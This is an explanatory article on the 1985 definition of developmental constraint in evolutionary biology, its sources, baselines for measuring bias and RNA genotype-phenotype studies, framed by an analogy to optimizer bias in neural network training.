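# Developmental constraint: its definitions and kinds since 1985, and what they say about optimizer bias in neural network training

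## Background on evolution, development and network training

A developmental constraint is a bias or limit on the variants that an organism's development can produce. The term comes from evolutionary biology, where nine biologists agreed on its standard definition in 1985. Biologists use it to explain why some forms that seem possible do not exist, while others appear repeatedly in separate lineages. Natural selection accounts for much of this, but it can act only on variants that development produces.

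Machine learning has a similar puzzle. Many different neural networks would fit a given set of training data equally well, yet training tends to produce some of them and not others. Whether the biologists' distinctions help here depends on how closely the two processes resemble each other, and judging that requires the basic vocabulary of both.

### Evolution as production and sorting

An organism's genotype is its set of hereditary constituents, mostly the DNA it received from its parents. Its phenotype is the set of its characteristics, such as size, shape, metabolism and movement. Dietrich and DiMarco (2026), in *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction*, trace both words to the Danish geneticist Wilhelm Johannsen, who introduced them in 1909 after breeding experiments with beans. Johannsen recognized that a population with a single smooth distribution of bean lengths could contain several pure-bred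 lines, each with its own average length, so plants that looked alike could differ in what they passed on to their offspring.

Development is the process that leads from genotype to phenotype. A fertilized egg divides, its descendants become different tissues, and the tissues form organs and limbs. In 1942 the embryologist Conrad Waddington pictured these processes as a network, in which a small disturbance early on can lead to abnormalities in many organs later. Because the processes are connected, a single genetic change may alter several traits, and several different genetic changes may produce the same trait or no visible difference.

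A mutation is a change in the hereditary material. Mutations are random only in the sense that they do not arise because the organism would benefit from them. Fitness is an organism's expected success in surviving and reproducing. Natural selection requires heritable variation that affects survival and reproduction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains.

Chance also changes the make-up of a population, a process called genetic drift. According to Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, a new favourable mutation with a selective advantage *s* has only a 2*s* probability of becoming established. A mutation that raises fitness by 1 percent therefore disappears about 98 times in 100. Drift can also carry the worse variant to fixation, where every member of the population has it. This is common when the population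 size *N* multiplied by *s* is about 1 or less, so a fitness difference of 1 percent in a population of 100 is at this threshold.

Fusco (2001), in *How many processes are responsible for phenotypic evolution?*, centres his account on the idea that selection and drift are both forms of sorting, meaning that they change how often different types occur in a given set. Vrba and Gould (1986), in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, also insist on separating sorting from selection. Sorting only describes who leaves more descendants, while selection is one possible cause of it. Production, the step in which variants arise, comes before sorting. Sorting can make a type disappear but cannot introduce a new one, so a form may be absent either because it arose and sorting removed it or because it never arose.

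The two steps alternate over many generations. Sorting in one generation determines which organisms reproduce, and therefore the starting point for the production of new variants in the next. A form that no single mutation could produce from the present population may become reachable after selection has changed the population.

### The dispute over development around 1980

The modern synthesis, the dominant theory of evolution in the twentieth century, joined Darwin's natural selection to Mendel's genetics. It defined evolution as a change in the frequencies of gene variants in a population. That definition does not mention development, and some biologists thought development did not belong in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolution and Development* cites Wallace's remark, made as late as 1986, that problems about individual development are unrelated to problems about evolution.

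Amundson, in *Development and Evolution*, traces the omission of development from evolutionary theory to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan. Embryologists had objected that nearly all the cells of a body carry the same genes, so Morgan's theory of the gene could not explain why one cell becomes bone and another muscle. Morgan responded by dividing genetics in two, a move Amundson describes as black-boxing the embryo. Transmission genetics would track how traits pass from parents to offspring, and developmental genetics, a task for the future, would find out how genes act in the embryo. Transmission genetics could proceed without developmental genetics, and did so with great success.

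Ignoring how development produces variation does little harm if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that mutation supplies small variants in every direction, so selection alone determines where a population goes. The second is that the supply is uneven, but selection is so strong that the unevenness hardly matters in the long run. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* attributes the second view to the modern synthesis, with development reduced to a source of raw material for selection. Neither assumption covers variants that development cannot produce, because even strong selection cannot favour a variant that never appears.

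Gould and Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining a feature by the use it serves. Their title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on four rounded arches. Wherever two of the arches meet, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Anyone who puts a dome on arches gets these spaces, whether or not they want them. The mosaicists fitted an evangelist into each of the four so well that a visitor might think the spaces exist to hold the pictures.

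Gould and Lewontin argued that evolutionists routinely divide an organism into traits and explain each trait as the best design for some function. Where a trait falls short of the best, evolutionists explain the shortfall as a trade-off against another trait. Gould and Lewontin objected that no failed explanation then counts against the method, because a new adaptive story replaces it. In one of their examples, Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs appeared and twice afterwards. The resident males grew less aggressive each time. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals mainly while a rival could still father the chicks, but the males may have learned that the intruder was a dummy. Barash could have distinguished the two explanations by showing some males the model for the first time after laying, but he did not. When other researchers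 repeated the work on a related species and failed to find the behaviour, they offered an adaptive reason for the difference.

In one of the alternatives that Gould and Lewontin list, selection explains a trait but not why populations develop it in different ways. On rocky, windy coasts in the Bahamas, land snails of the genus *Cerion* almost always have white, thick, squat shells. Development can produce whiteness in at least two ways, thickness in two, and squatness through three patterns of growth, and all 12 combinations occur. Selection explains why the shells have these traits, but not why snails on different islands took different routes to them. Gould and Lewontin attribute that difference to history, meaning which way the first steps happened to go. The example is suggestive rather than conclusive, because they did not measure the fitness of the 12 combinations. They had no reason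 to think one better than another, but that does not show that all were equally fit.

The same paper described developmental constraints as perhaps the most powerful restriction on evolutionary pathways, since an early error in an embryo tends to get worse as development continues. In *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, Brigandt credits the paper with making the term widely known. The paper emphasized the limits of selection, whereas the biologist Pere Alberch focused on how variation is produced. According to *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* (Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, 2024), Alberch held that variants would fill only part of the space of conceivable forms even without selection, so biologists had to study the mechanisms that generate variation as well as those that retain it.

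Defenders of the modern synthesis mostly granted that constraints exist but denied that they matter much. Charlesworth, Lande and Slatkin wrote in 1982 that constraints of history and development had always been part of the theory. Brigandt finds this hard to reconcile with the models in their paper, none of which took developmental constraints into account effectively. The two sides still disagreed about the relative strength of constraints, which general argument could not settle.

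### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear operation to the sum. The architecture is the fixed plan of how many layers there are, how many units each contains and what connects to what. It determines which functions the network can compute, and the weights determine which one it does compute.

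Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. If θ stands for the whole list of weights, the loss L(θ) is zero when every output matches the right answer and grows as the outputs move away from it. Gradient descent begins from an initialization, usually a set of small random numbers, and then repeats one step many times:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

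The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the steps noisy. This method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Gradient descent is one of several optimizers. Many of the others multiply the gradient by a matrix before taking the step, so that some directions count for more than others. As long as the matrix is invertible, this changes the path training takes but not the loss L or the points where its gradient is zero. If the loss were shaped like a single bowl, the path would affect only how quickly training reached the bottom. But a neural network's loss has many minima, and an optimizer uses only local information,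 the slope at the current point. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have relied too heavily on the bowl picture by comparing optimizers on speed, when different optimizers can also reach minima with different properties.

Training usually aims for good test performance, meaning performance on examples that were not in the training data. The training loss L(θ) does not depend on these examples, so two networks with the same training loss may perform very differently on them.

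### Solutions with equal loss

Counting equations and unknowns explains how such ties arise. Suppose a network has *D* weights and must produce *q* numbers for each of *N* training examples. A perfect fit imposes *qN* equations on *D* unknowns. If *D* is smaller than *qN*, usually no setting of the weights satisfies them all. If *D* is larger, the network is overparameterized, and provided it can fit the data at all, the perfect solutions generally form a continuous set of *D* − *qN* dimensions, just as two equations in three unknowns generally leave a line. With a million weights and one number to produce for each of 10,000 examples, that set has 990,000 dimensions. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that for such networks one must ask which global minimum training converges to, as well as whether it converges to one.

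Some of these ties make no practical difference. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. Other solutions match on every training example but differ on other inputs. Varma and Hassibi (2025) discuss this second kind in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, observing that the infinitely many perfect fits of an overparameterized model vary in how well they generalize, and that the algorithm determines which one training reaches.

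Loss preference is the ranking of solutions by loss alone, so it does not distinguish between solutions with equal loss. Optimizer bias, usually called implicit bias in the literature, is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also separates the implicit preference that an algorithm imposes from what a network can represent. Some writers use "implicit bias" only for a tendency towards solutions that generalize well, but an algorithm may just as well tend consistently towards solutions that generalize badly.

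*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) analyses a solvable case of optimizer bias. A "student" network, whose units square their inputs, is trained to match a "teacher" network of the same type. When the teacher has more than one hidden unit, the student has a continuous set of zero-loss solutions. With a small learning rate, SGD always ends at the one closest to its initialization. This follows from a conservation law, under which certain quantities stay constant during training and confine the weights to one part of the set. The loss does not depend on the initialization, so the preference comes from the optimizer. The loss is averaged over all possible inputs rather than a finite sample, so every zero-loss student computes the same function as the teacher, and the optimizer's bias affects only which weights are reached. Showing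 that an optimizer favours certain weights is therefore not enough to show that it favours certain functions.

### The question common to both fields

Researchers have already compared network training to evolution. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, complained in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that researchers tell just-so stories about the parts of a finished network, when some of those parts may be vestiges or side effects of training. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), she adapted the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line about biology to say that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of SGD. She also grants that SGD is not literally biological evolution.

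Evolution works on a population, in which mutation produces variants without regard to their fitness and sorting follows. Gradient descent ordinarily changes a single set of weights and computes each change from the slope of the loss, so the criterion for judging candidates also helps determine the next one. No part of training corresponds neatly to mutation. Together with the loss, the architecture, initialization, learning rate and update rule all help determine which solutions training can reach easily.

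When a type of snail shell or a trained network's solution is common, we can ask whether the criterion favoured it or whether the process that supplies the candidates produced it more readily than the alternatives.

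## The 1985 definition, clause by clause

Biologists' standard definition of a developmental constraint came out of a conference at Mountain Lake. Richard Burian, a philosopher of biology, organized the conference and then wrote *Developmental Constraints and Evolution* (1985) with eight biologists: John Maynard Smith, Stuart Kauffman, Pere Alberch, John Campbell, Brian Goodwin, Russell Lande, David Raup and Lewis Wolpert.

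The nine disagreed about how much constraints explain. Lande had co-written the 1982 paper that defended the modern synthesis against the claims made for constraints. Alberch emphasized how development generates variation. Goodwin and Kauffman looked for the origins of biological order in physics and the behaviour of complex systems. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller see this disagreement in the text, which repeatedly discusses genes although most of the constraints it describes are not genetic. The paper grants at the start that constraints "undoubtedly play a significant role in evolution", but near the end it advises "extreme caution" about attributing evolutionary trends to them.

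Population geneticists became somewhat less hostile to developmental constraint once Maynard Smith had put his name to it. Menser (2003), in *On the Evolutionary Significance of Developmental Constraints*, attributes the 1985 paper's success to a definition loose enough for opponents to share. Both Goodwin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who gives selection the leading part in evolution, start from it. Menser sides with Alberch and wanted a stronger statement, but some of the wording supports this criticism.

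### What the wording admits and excludes

Maynard Smith and colleagues defined a developmental constraint as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes or a limitation on phenotypic variability". The bias or limitation must be caused by "the structure, character, composition, or dynamics of the developmental system".

A bias makes some variants arise more often than others, while a limitation narrows the range of variants, in the extreme case to none. Either can occur without the other. Suppose we expect mutations in a snail population to change shell height and shell width by about 2 millimetres each. If both change by only 1 millimetre, development limits variability without favouring a direction. If height changes by 3 millimetres and width by 1, development favours changes in height, though every combination may remain possible. Both conclusions depend on the expected 2 millimetres,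 and justifying such a baseline is a separate problem.

A constraint can have exceptions, because a bias is enough to count as one. Oaks and other dicotyledons thicken their trunks as they age, which allows the trunks to taper and branch. Palms lack this secondary thickening, and most have a single unbranched trunk of nearly uniform width, though some do branch. Maynard Smith and colleagues did not conclude from these exceptions that palms are unconstrained. A bias that makes a lineage more likely to enter one pathway than another can affect the outcome of evolution even if the other pathway stays open. Brigandt also stresses that biologists of the 1980s meant more by the term than that certain variants were impossible.

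The word "production" means that the bias affects which variants arise, before any sorting among them. This excludes cases where variants arise but selection removes them. Kangaroos, for example, might eventually move better by running on two legs than by leaping, but the first changes towards running would make them worse at leaping. If such animals arise and leave fewer offspring, selection rather than development explains why no kangaroos run.

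"Production" appears only in the first half of the definition. The second half refers to "phenotypic variability", which could include the variability that remains after some embryos have died. Two-headed vertebrates occasionally occur, but three-headed ones seemingly never do. Alberch attributed such patterns to the rules of development. Cao, Garai and colleagues (2024), in *The logic of monsters*, reply that selection acts throughout the life cycle, so some forms may die before anyone can observe them. The definition does not specify the stage at which to count variants, and the choice could change the result. If some embryos began to form three heads but died within days, a count of early embryos would show that development produces the form, while a count of newborns would suggest that it never does.

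"Variant phenotypes" refers to differences in organisms' form and traits, which can change in a different pattern from their genes. Hair follicles form when a sheet of cells folds inward, and feathers begin when a similar sheet folds outward. The direction depends on how strongly filaments inside the cells contract. A gradual genetic change in contractile strength can therefore have no visible effect until it crosses a threshold and the fold reverses. Menser observes that there is no intermediate state in which the sheet folds half inward and half outward. Continuous genetic variation can thus produce discontinuous phenotypes. Several different genetic changes can also produce the same phenotype, such as a wingless chicken.

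The causal condition excludes gaps that development did not cause. A variant may be missing because the population is small and the right mutation has not yet occurred, or because a storm killed the few animals that had it. To show that the developmental system is the cause, biologists can disturb it and see how it responds. Frogs that lose toes during evolution tend to lose the first toe, whereas salamanders tend to lose the fourth and fifth. Alberch and Gale treated embryonic limb buds with a chemical that stops cells dividing, leaving fewer cells to make toes. The frogs again tended to lose the first toe and the salamanders the fourth and fifth. In each group, the toes that form last are the first to be lost. Both groups received the same treatment, so the difference came from the embryos.

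Galis and colleagues object that digits disappear in evolution because the embryo destroys rudiments that have already formed. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller answer that this would still not explain why frogs and salamanders lose different toes. The experiment directly shows a bias in living embryos. We can only infer that this bias played a role in the evolutionary losses, but the inference is strong because the experimental and evolutionary patterns match in both frogs and salamanders.

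The definition does not mention adaptation, so a biologist can identify a constraint without showing that an organism is badly designed. A useful trait may owe its form partly to a constraint. Maynard Smith and colleagues saw no general reason to suppose that developmental mechanisms arose because they make particular phenotypes easy to produce.

The definition also allows for constraints that selection helped to create. Over many generations, selection may favour embryos that reach the same outcome despite mutations or changes in their surroundings. This steadiness is called canalization. Once a trait has no heritable variation left, selection has no alternatives to remove, so it can no longer keep the trait constant. Maynard Smith and colleagues count the trait from then on as the product of a constraint. Menser takes this as a reason to study development even where selection acted first,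 since the past and present causes differ.

### Five sources of constraint

Menser groups the sources in the paper under four headings, which become five if physical law and the properties of materials count separately.

The law of the lever is a physical constraint on skeletons. Let *a* be the distance from a joint to the point where a muscle pulls, and *b* the distance from the joint to the end of the limb. Ignoring friction, the force at the end is *a*/*b* times the muscle's force, and the speed at the end is *b*/*a* times the muscle's speed. Doubling *b* doubles the speed and halves the force. This trade-off holds equally for a crowbar, and explaining it requires no history of selection.

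The example fits the definition awkwardly. The law of the lever governs what a finished limb can do, whatever process built it, so the developmental system does not cause this constraint in any ordinary sense. Gould and Lewontin had kept such architectural constraints apart from developmental ones. Maynard Smith and colleagues called both developmental constraints, which made the category broader than a strict reading of the causal condition allows. Menser thinks they were right, because organisms are complex systems and such systems are especially important in development.

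A material's properties restrict anything made from it. A lineage may also come to depend on one material, such as chitin, the stiff, chemically resistant substance in the outer covering of insects. The properties of chitin follow from its chemistry, but a lineage's dependence on it is a historical fact and may change.

Complex systems are another source of constraint. Their parts interact to produce regular behaviour, such as the heartbeat or the body's daily rhythms. A more speculative example, which Menser connects with Kauffman, concerns cell types. A cell of a given type can usually turn into only one or two other types, although a body may contain more than a hundred. If each type could give rise to at most two others, reaching 100 final types would take at least seven rounds of branching, and a cell partway through would already have lost access to most of them. Such development makes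 some tissue changes easy and others very indirect.

The storage and retrieval of genetic information is another source, because the genetic system affects how likely a lineage is to produce favourable new genotypes. If one mutation occurs ten times as often as another, the resulting phenotypes will tend to arise at unequal rates because of a difference that exists before any embryo begins to develop. Whether this is a developmental constraint depends on whether the "developmental system" includes the machinery that copies and alters genes. Maynard Smith and colleagues included it, though Menser finds them inconsistent on the point. They also discussed enzymes that alter a gene in direct response to an environmental stimulus, but Menser doubts that this is a bias in the usual sense.

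The remaining source is the pathways of development that a group of organisms has evolved. The limb of four-legged vertebrates is a standard example, and the palms' lack of secondary thickening is another. The paper mostly discusses these pathways. Unlike physical law, which is "universal", they are "local" to some groups.

### Evidence and open questions

Maynard Smith and colleagues proposed three procedures for identifying constraints and, separately, four tests for telling developmental constraints from selective ones. They also drew on observations such as traits that are fixed in one species but variable in another, and ancestral features that reappear in a lineage that had lost them. These patterns suggest that some variants are more accessible than others.

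Disturbed development is more informative. Many natural populations look rather uniform, but populations carrying a mutation that disrupts an important feature are highly variable. This suggests that normal development can mask genetic differences until something disturbs it, and that the uniformity then does not come from a shortage of genetic variation.

A case from Hawaii is harder to interpret. Males in two races of the fruit fly *Drosophila* use leg bristles in courtship, and the number of bristles varies much more in a newly evolved row than in the older row beside it. Development of the older row may have become steadier over evolutionary time, but selection may also have had less time to remove variation from the new row.

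This ambiguity recurs in the larger questions that the paper left open, including what explains stasis, the persistence of a form with little change over long periods. Stabilizing selection can keep a trait near an intermediate value by removing extremes on both sides. Maynard Smith and colleagues argued that where a trait has heritable variation and still does not change, such selection can explain the stasis without a constraint. They found these cases the most interesting and paradoxical. A developmental constraint is a possible explanation when heritable variation is absent, as it may be for the two-sided symmetry of many animals, but the absence of such variation is difficult to establish.

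Menser objects that this division is too neat. He cites Futuyma's report of laboratory studies in which genetic variation remained high while phenotypic variation was limited. Development could be absorbing the genetic differences, so finding genetic variation does not by itself rule out development. It does not rule out selection either. The objection mainly shows that biologists need to measure genetic and phenotypic variation separately.

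Evolutionary trends, in which a lineage changes in one direction over a long time, raised a similar problem. Fisher and Haldane had held that a bias in variation could not produce evolutionary change against opposing selection. Maynard Smith and colleagues challenged this, largely by pointing to mechanisms in cells and chromosomes, on which selection may also act. They concluded that the contributions of development and selection are often difficult or impossible to separate. Alberch went further in his own papers. He thought that the dynamics of development control which novelties recur, while selection, population size and breeding structure affect which of them spread.

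The paper also did not settle how far selection shapes development's capacity to vary. This capacity includes plasticity, the ability of one genotype to develop differently in different environments. Maynard Smith and colleagues suggested that in long-successful populations selection may reduce both plasticity and the variability of mutant phenotypes. Menser complains that they first present selection as the principal cause of developmental constraints and later treat it as a less common one. Neither position follows from the definition, which applies to a constraint whether or not selection produced it.

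### Mechanistic and variational meanings

Biologists also use "developmental constraint" in what Cao and colleagues call the mechanistic sense, to mean a structure, condition or process that limits how another developmental process in the same organism can proceed. A mechanistic constraint typically acts at a larger scale of space or time than the process it limits. For example, the edge of a tissue can restrict how the cells within it move and arrange themselves. The 1985 definition describes a variational constraint, which is a limit that development places on the variation in a population.

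Biologists study mechanistic constraints with embryo models, which are clumps of stem cells grown in a dish that form some of the structures of an embryo. One type, the gastruloid, elongates and forms a head-to-tail pattern of gene activity. The pattern scales with the size of the clump only if the clump starts with roughly 100 to 1,000 cells. When researchers add a gel containing material normally found between cells at the right moment, gastruloids also form a neural tube and the blocks of tissue that would give rise to vertebrae and muscle. Physical surroundings therefore help determine which structures the same kind of cells can form.

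A researcher can test a mechanistic claim by altering the suspected constraint and observing how the other process responds. Testing a variational claim requires comparing many individuals to see which forms appear and how often. The two claims are related, because altering a mechanistic constraint can change which variants a population produces, but the truth of one does not guarantee the truth of the other. For example, eggshells might confine the growth of every embryo in a population. This could make the animals more alike if all the shells had the same shape, but it could make them differ if the shells differed.

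### Other definitions

By 1991 the word "constraint" had spread so widely that Antonovics and van Tienderen titled a paper *Ontoecogenophyloconstraints? The chaos of constraint terminology*. The invented word combines ontogenetic, ecological, genetic and phylogenetic constraints. These labels name a supposed cause, but a reader also needs to know what the cause restricts and compared with what. For example, a shortage of prey and a rule of limb growth may both keep a species from becoming larger, but the shortage acts on animals that already exist, while the rule affects which animals can arise. The 1985 definition specifies the cause and what it affects, but leaves the comparison open.

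Later definitions changed different parts of the 1985 definition. In the widely used textbook *Developmental Biology*, Gilbert (2000) keeps the emphasis on production and on change being easier in some directions than others. But he defines developmental constraints as "restraints on phenotype production" and attributes them to interactions between an organism's modules, or semi-independent parts.

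Reeve and Sherman (1993) based the definition on survival instead of production. They called a phenotype developmentally constrained when its alternatives would seriously disrupt development and so make the organism less likely to survive. Under this definition, the central case is embryos that die because their parts fail to form properly, which might not count at all under a strict reading of "production". Cao and colleagues agree that many apparent constraints are of this kind, but consider the definition too narrow because some variants never arise and so cannot be eliminated.

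Gould made a more radical change in *A Developmental Constraint in Cerion* (1989), which returned to the Bahamian land snails he had written about with Lewontin. A snail with larger whorls (the turns of its shell) reaches adult size in fewer whorls, which makes the shell squatter. Gould called this the jigsaw constraint. Whether selection or something else enlarges the whorls, the shell becomes squatter as long as adult size stays within a narrow range, and the effect is stronger when the range is narrower. The constraint depends on both a pattern of growth found in *Cerion* and geometry that applies to anything filling a space.

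The jigsaw effect is a developmental constraint under the 1985 definition because the way the snail grows biases which shells arise. Gould instead defined constraint relative to a theory, as a cause of evolutionary change or direction that lies outside the theory's standard explanation. Darwinian theory's standard explanation is natural selection, so the jigsaw effect counts as a constraint, even when it directs change rather than preventing it. It would not be a constraint in a theory that already treated the rules of growth as a standard cause of evolution.

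## What a bias is measured against

We call a coin biased if it lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, because a fair coin would land heads about 500 times. Maynard Smith and colleagues defined a developmental constraint partly as a bias, but did not specify the baseline for measuring it. Biologists have mainly used two baselines, one in which every form is equally likely to arise and one in which every mutation is equally likely, whatever forms result. The same organisms can look strongly biased relative to one baseline and hardly biased relative to the other.

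### Alberch's thought experiment

In a 1982 paper, Pere Alberch proposed a thought experiment about the gaps between living forms, and Amundson describes it in detail in *Two Concepts of Constraint*. Suppose two measurements, *x* and *y*, capture the shape of an organism. If we plot every organism we can find in the space defined by these measurements, called a morphospace, the points fall into clusters with empty space between them. One cluster might be the ordinary fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and another its wingless mutants. The missing forms may be ones that selection has eliminated, or ones that development cannot produce.

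To distinguish these explanations, Alberch imagined breeding the members of one cluster for many generations with as little selection as possible. The experimenters would make the animals mate at random, prevent competition between them, and use mutagens to increase variation. They would also record malformed embryos that died, so that they didn't mistake a form that died early for one that never arose.

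If selection had created the gaps, the descendants should gradually fill the morphospace smoothly. If development had created them, the descendants should cluster again, mostly in the groups already found in nature. A few small new clusters would also appear, of forms that development can produce but selection normally removes. Alberch favoured this second outcome.

### The assumption of equal variation

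Without selection, forms would fill the morphospace smoothly only if new variants arose equally easily in every direction from any starting form. In *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, Salazar-Ciudad (2021) calls this assumption the isotropic expectation. Biologists have rarely stated it outright, though Salazar-Ciudad thinks the modern synthesis depended on it.

He uses limbs to illustrate what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose long, thin limbs would be best, but development cannot make a limb both very long and very thin. The population may then evolve limbs that are long but thicker, or thin but shorter.

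Most traits change when breeders select for them, but this is only weak support for the assumption that traits vary equally in all directions. In one experiment, researchers bred butterflies for a larger front eyespot and a smaller rear eyespot on the forewing, and also for the reverse. Both attempts worked, and the researchers concluded that development did not constrain the pattern. But their success shows only that variation existed in those two directions. According to Salazar-Ciudad, the few studies that measured many traits at once in natural populations found variation in many directions but not in all.

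Whether variation is equal also depends on the scale of measurement. If a snail shell is 20 millimetres high and 10 millimetres wide, and mutations typically change each measurement by 1 millimetre, then height and width vary equally in millimetres. In percentage terms, height varies by 5 percent and width by 10 percent, so the same mutations seem to favour changes in width. Anyone who uses equal variation as a baseline must therefore justify the choice of scale too.

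### The objection that no form exists without development

Salazar-Ciudad mainly objects that nobody has had a biological reason to expect equal variation. An animal has a shape only because its cells divide, move, contract and signal to one another. A mutation changes the shape by changing these interactions, so it has no default effect on shape that development could distort.

He illustrates the point with a computer simulation of a flat sheet of cells. Cells along one edge release a signal, which weakens with distance. The other cells contract on one side in proportion to the signal they receive, so the sheet bends, most sharply near that edge. Mutations that alter the strength of these interactions can only make the whole sheet more or less curved, or change how quickly the curvature fades with distance. For the curvature to increase again farther from the edge, the cells would need a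 substantially different network of interactions, which would take many mutations. A system able to vary in every direction would have to be extraordinarily complex.

Cao and colleagues raise the same objection to the 1985 definition. To show that development biases which variants are produced, we would need to know which variants would be produced without it, but in multicellular organisms development is how variants are produced. They consider the claim that a lizard's foot with 13 toes is genetically possible but that development prohibits it. They find this claim unclear because genes do not make a foot without development. No experiment could show how limbs would vary without the influence of the mechanisms that build them.

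In an earlier book chapter, *Making evolutionary predictions about the structure of development and morphology*, Salazar-Ciudad concluded that developmental constraints cannot be tested, since development is always present. This objection refutes one picture of constraint, in which genes could produce a full range of forms and development blocks some of them. It also creates trouble for the causal part of the 1985 definition, because "caused by the developmental system" suggests a comparison with what would have happened without that system. But the conclusion goes too far, because other kinds of comparison are still possible.

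One way to measure a bias is to compare two developmental systems. When Alberch and Gale gave frog and salamander embryos the same treatment, the two groups tended to lose different toes. Each group serves as a baseline for the other, so the comparison doesn't require a hypothetical toe that forms without development. Cao and colleagues accept comparisons of this kind. However, the result shows only that frogs are more prone than salamanders to lose the first toe, not that either group departs from some neutral pattern.

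Equality can also be a baseline for comparison even when nobody expects it. A linguist can measure how unevenly letters occur in English by comparing their frequencies with 1 in 26, without expecting *q* to be as common as *e*. The result describes the unevenness but does not identify its cause. Biologists can describe the clustering of forms in a morphospace in the same way, as long as they do not assume that every empty region needs an explanation.

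Finally, a baseline can come from knowledge of development. The palaeontologist David Raup used a simple mathematical model of shell growth to work out which coiled shells molluscs should be able to make, and then asked why some of them do not occur. If the model is right, growth could produce the missing shells, so development cannot be the reason they are missing. Salazar-Ciudad approves of this approach and proposes that biologists study a system's "variational properties", the set of forms it produces when mutations alter the strength of its interactions or when its environment changes. If a natural population contains only a small part of that set, selection or drift has probably removed the rest. He adds that biologists do not yet understand development well enough to do this for most organisms.

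### Counting genotypes

Some biological systems are simple enough for researchers to work out which phenotype each genotype produces. This rule is the genotype-phenotype map. With the map in hand, they can treat every genotype as equally likely and count the results. The frequency of a phenotype *p* is then

f(p) = (number of genotypes that produce *p*) / (total number of genotypes)

Suppose a genotype has four positions, each either 0 or 1, and the 2⁴ = 16 possible genotypes produce four phenotypes.

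| Phenotype | Genotypes that produce it | Frequency if all genotypes are equally likely | Frequency if all phenotypes are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| D | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

A genotype drawn uniformly at random produces phenotype A ten times as often as phenotype C. Selection cannot explain the difference if the draw ignores fitness. The calculation does not require variants that arise without development, because development, or whatever process links genotype to phenotype, still determines which phenotype each genotype produces.

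In *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution of non-coding RNA*, Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015) call drawing genotypes uniformly G-sampling and drawing phenotypes uniformly P-sampling. They summarize the difference with the entropy H = −Σ f(p) log₂ f(p), from which 2^H gives an effective number of phenotypes. In the example, H is about 1.42 and 2^H is about 2.7, so the four phenotypes are about as diverse as 2.7 equally common ones. Dividing 2^H by the actual number of phenotypes gives a "bias ratio" of about 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias, and a ratio near 0 would mean that a tiny share of the phenotypes takes up most of the genotypes.

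Both baselines involve choices. P-sampling requires a list of possible phenotypes, and *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed* points out that some shapes one can draw on paper have no genotype. If we listed six drawable shapes in the example but only four had genotypes, the equal share would fall from 1/4 to 1/6, and phenotype B, which had matched the expected frequency, would count as overrepresented. G-sampling treats all genotypes as equally likely, which real mutation does not. If mutation produced C's only genotype five times as often as each of the others, C's frequency would rise from 1/16 to 5/20, or 1/4, with no change in the map. Treating genotypes as equally likely separates the map's effect from that of uneven mutation.

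### RNA shapes in nature

RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, called nucleotides. The chain folds back on itself, and some nucleotides bond in pairs. The pattern of bonds, called the secondary structure, strongly influences what the molecule can do. Dingle, Schaper and Louis studied non-coding RNA, which functions in the cell directly instead of carrying instructions for a protein. They treated the nucleotide sequence as the genotype and the secondary structure as the phenotype, and used standard software to predict the lowest-energy structure.

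There are 4²⁰, or about 10¹², sequences of 20 nucleotides, and the software had folded all of them into 11,218 different bonded structures and one structure with no bonds. The most common structures had more than ten billion times as many sequences as the rarest, and 5 percent of the structures accounted for 58 percent of the sequences. The researchers then took 7,327 natural fruit fly sequences of this length from a database and worked out how many sequences share each one's structure. The resulting distribution was close to the one from G-sampling and far from the one from P-sampling.

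Longer chains have too many possible sequences to fold them all, so the researchers sampled sequences at random and estimated the rest. For 55 nucleotides, they estimated about 4 × 10¹² possible structures. Around 0.1 percent of these account for about 75 percent of the sequences and include about 75 percent of the natural structures. The match with G-sampling held for chains of up to 126 nucleotides, the longest they studied.

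The same software folded both the natural and the random sequences, so an error in the software could make the two look alike. The researchers also counted stacks, which are unbroken runs of bonded pairs, in 214 natural structures that others had determined by experiment. For a chain of 100 nucleotides, their formulas give an average of about 7 stacks under G-sampling and about 17 under P-sampling. The measured structures agreed with G-sampling, which reduces the concern about the software.

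*Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021) tested this more directly by grouping similar structures into broader shapes, so that the same shape turned up often enough to count. Between one and five million random sequences at each length yielded 224 of the 225 shapes in a large database of natural RNA. For 126 nucleotides, about 10¹² shapes are possible, but only 68 appeared in the database. The shapes' frequencies in the random samples and in the database were also similar, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95 on a logarithmic scale. The comparison assumes that the database reflects how common shapes are in nature. One exception is the cloverleaf shape of transfer RNA, which Dingle and colleagues think is overrepresented because scientists have studied it so much.

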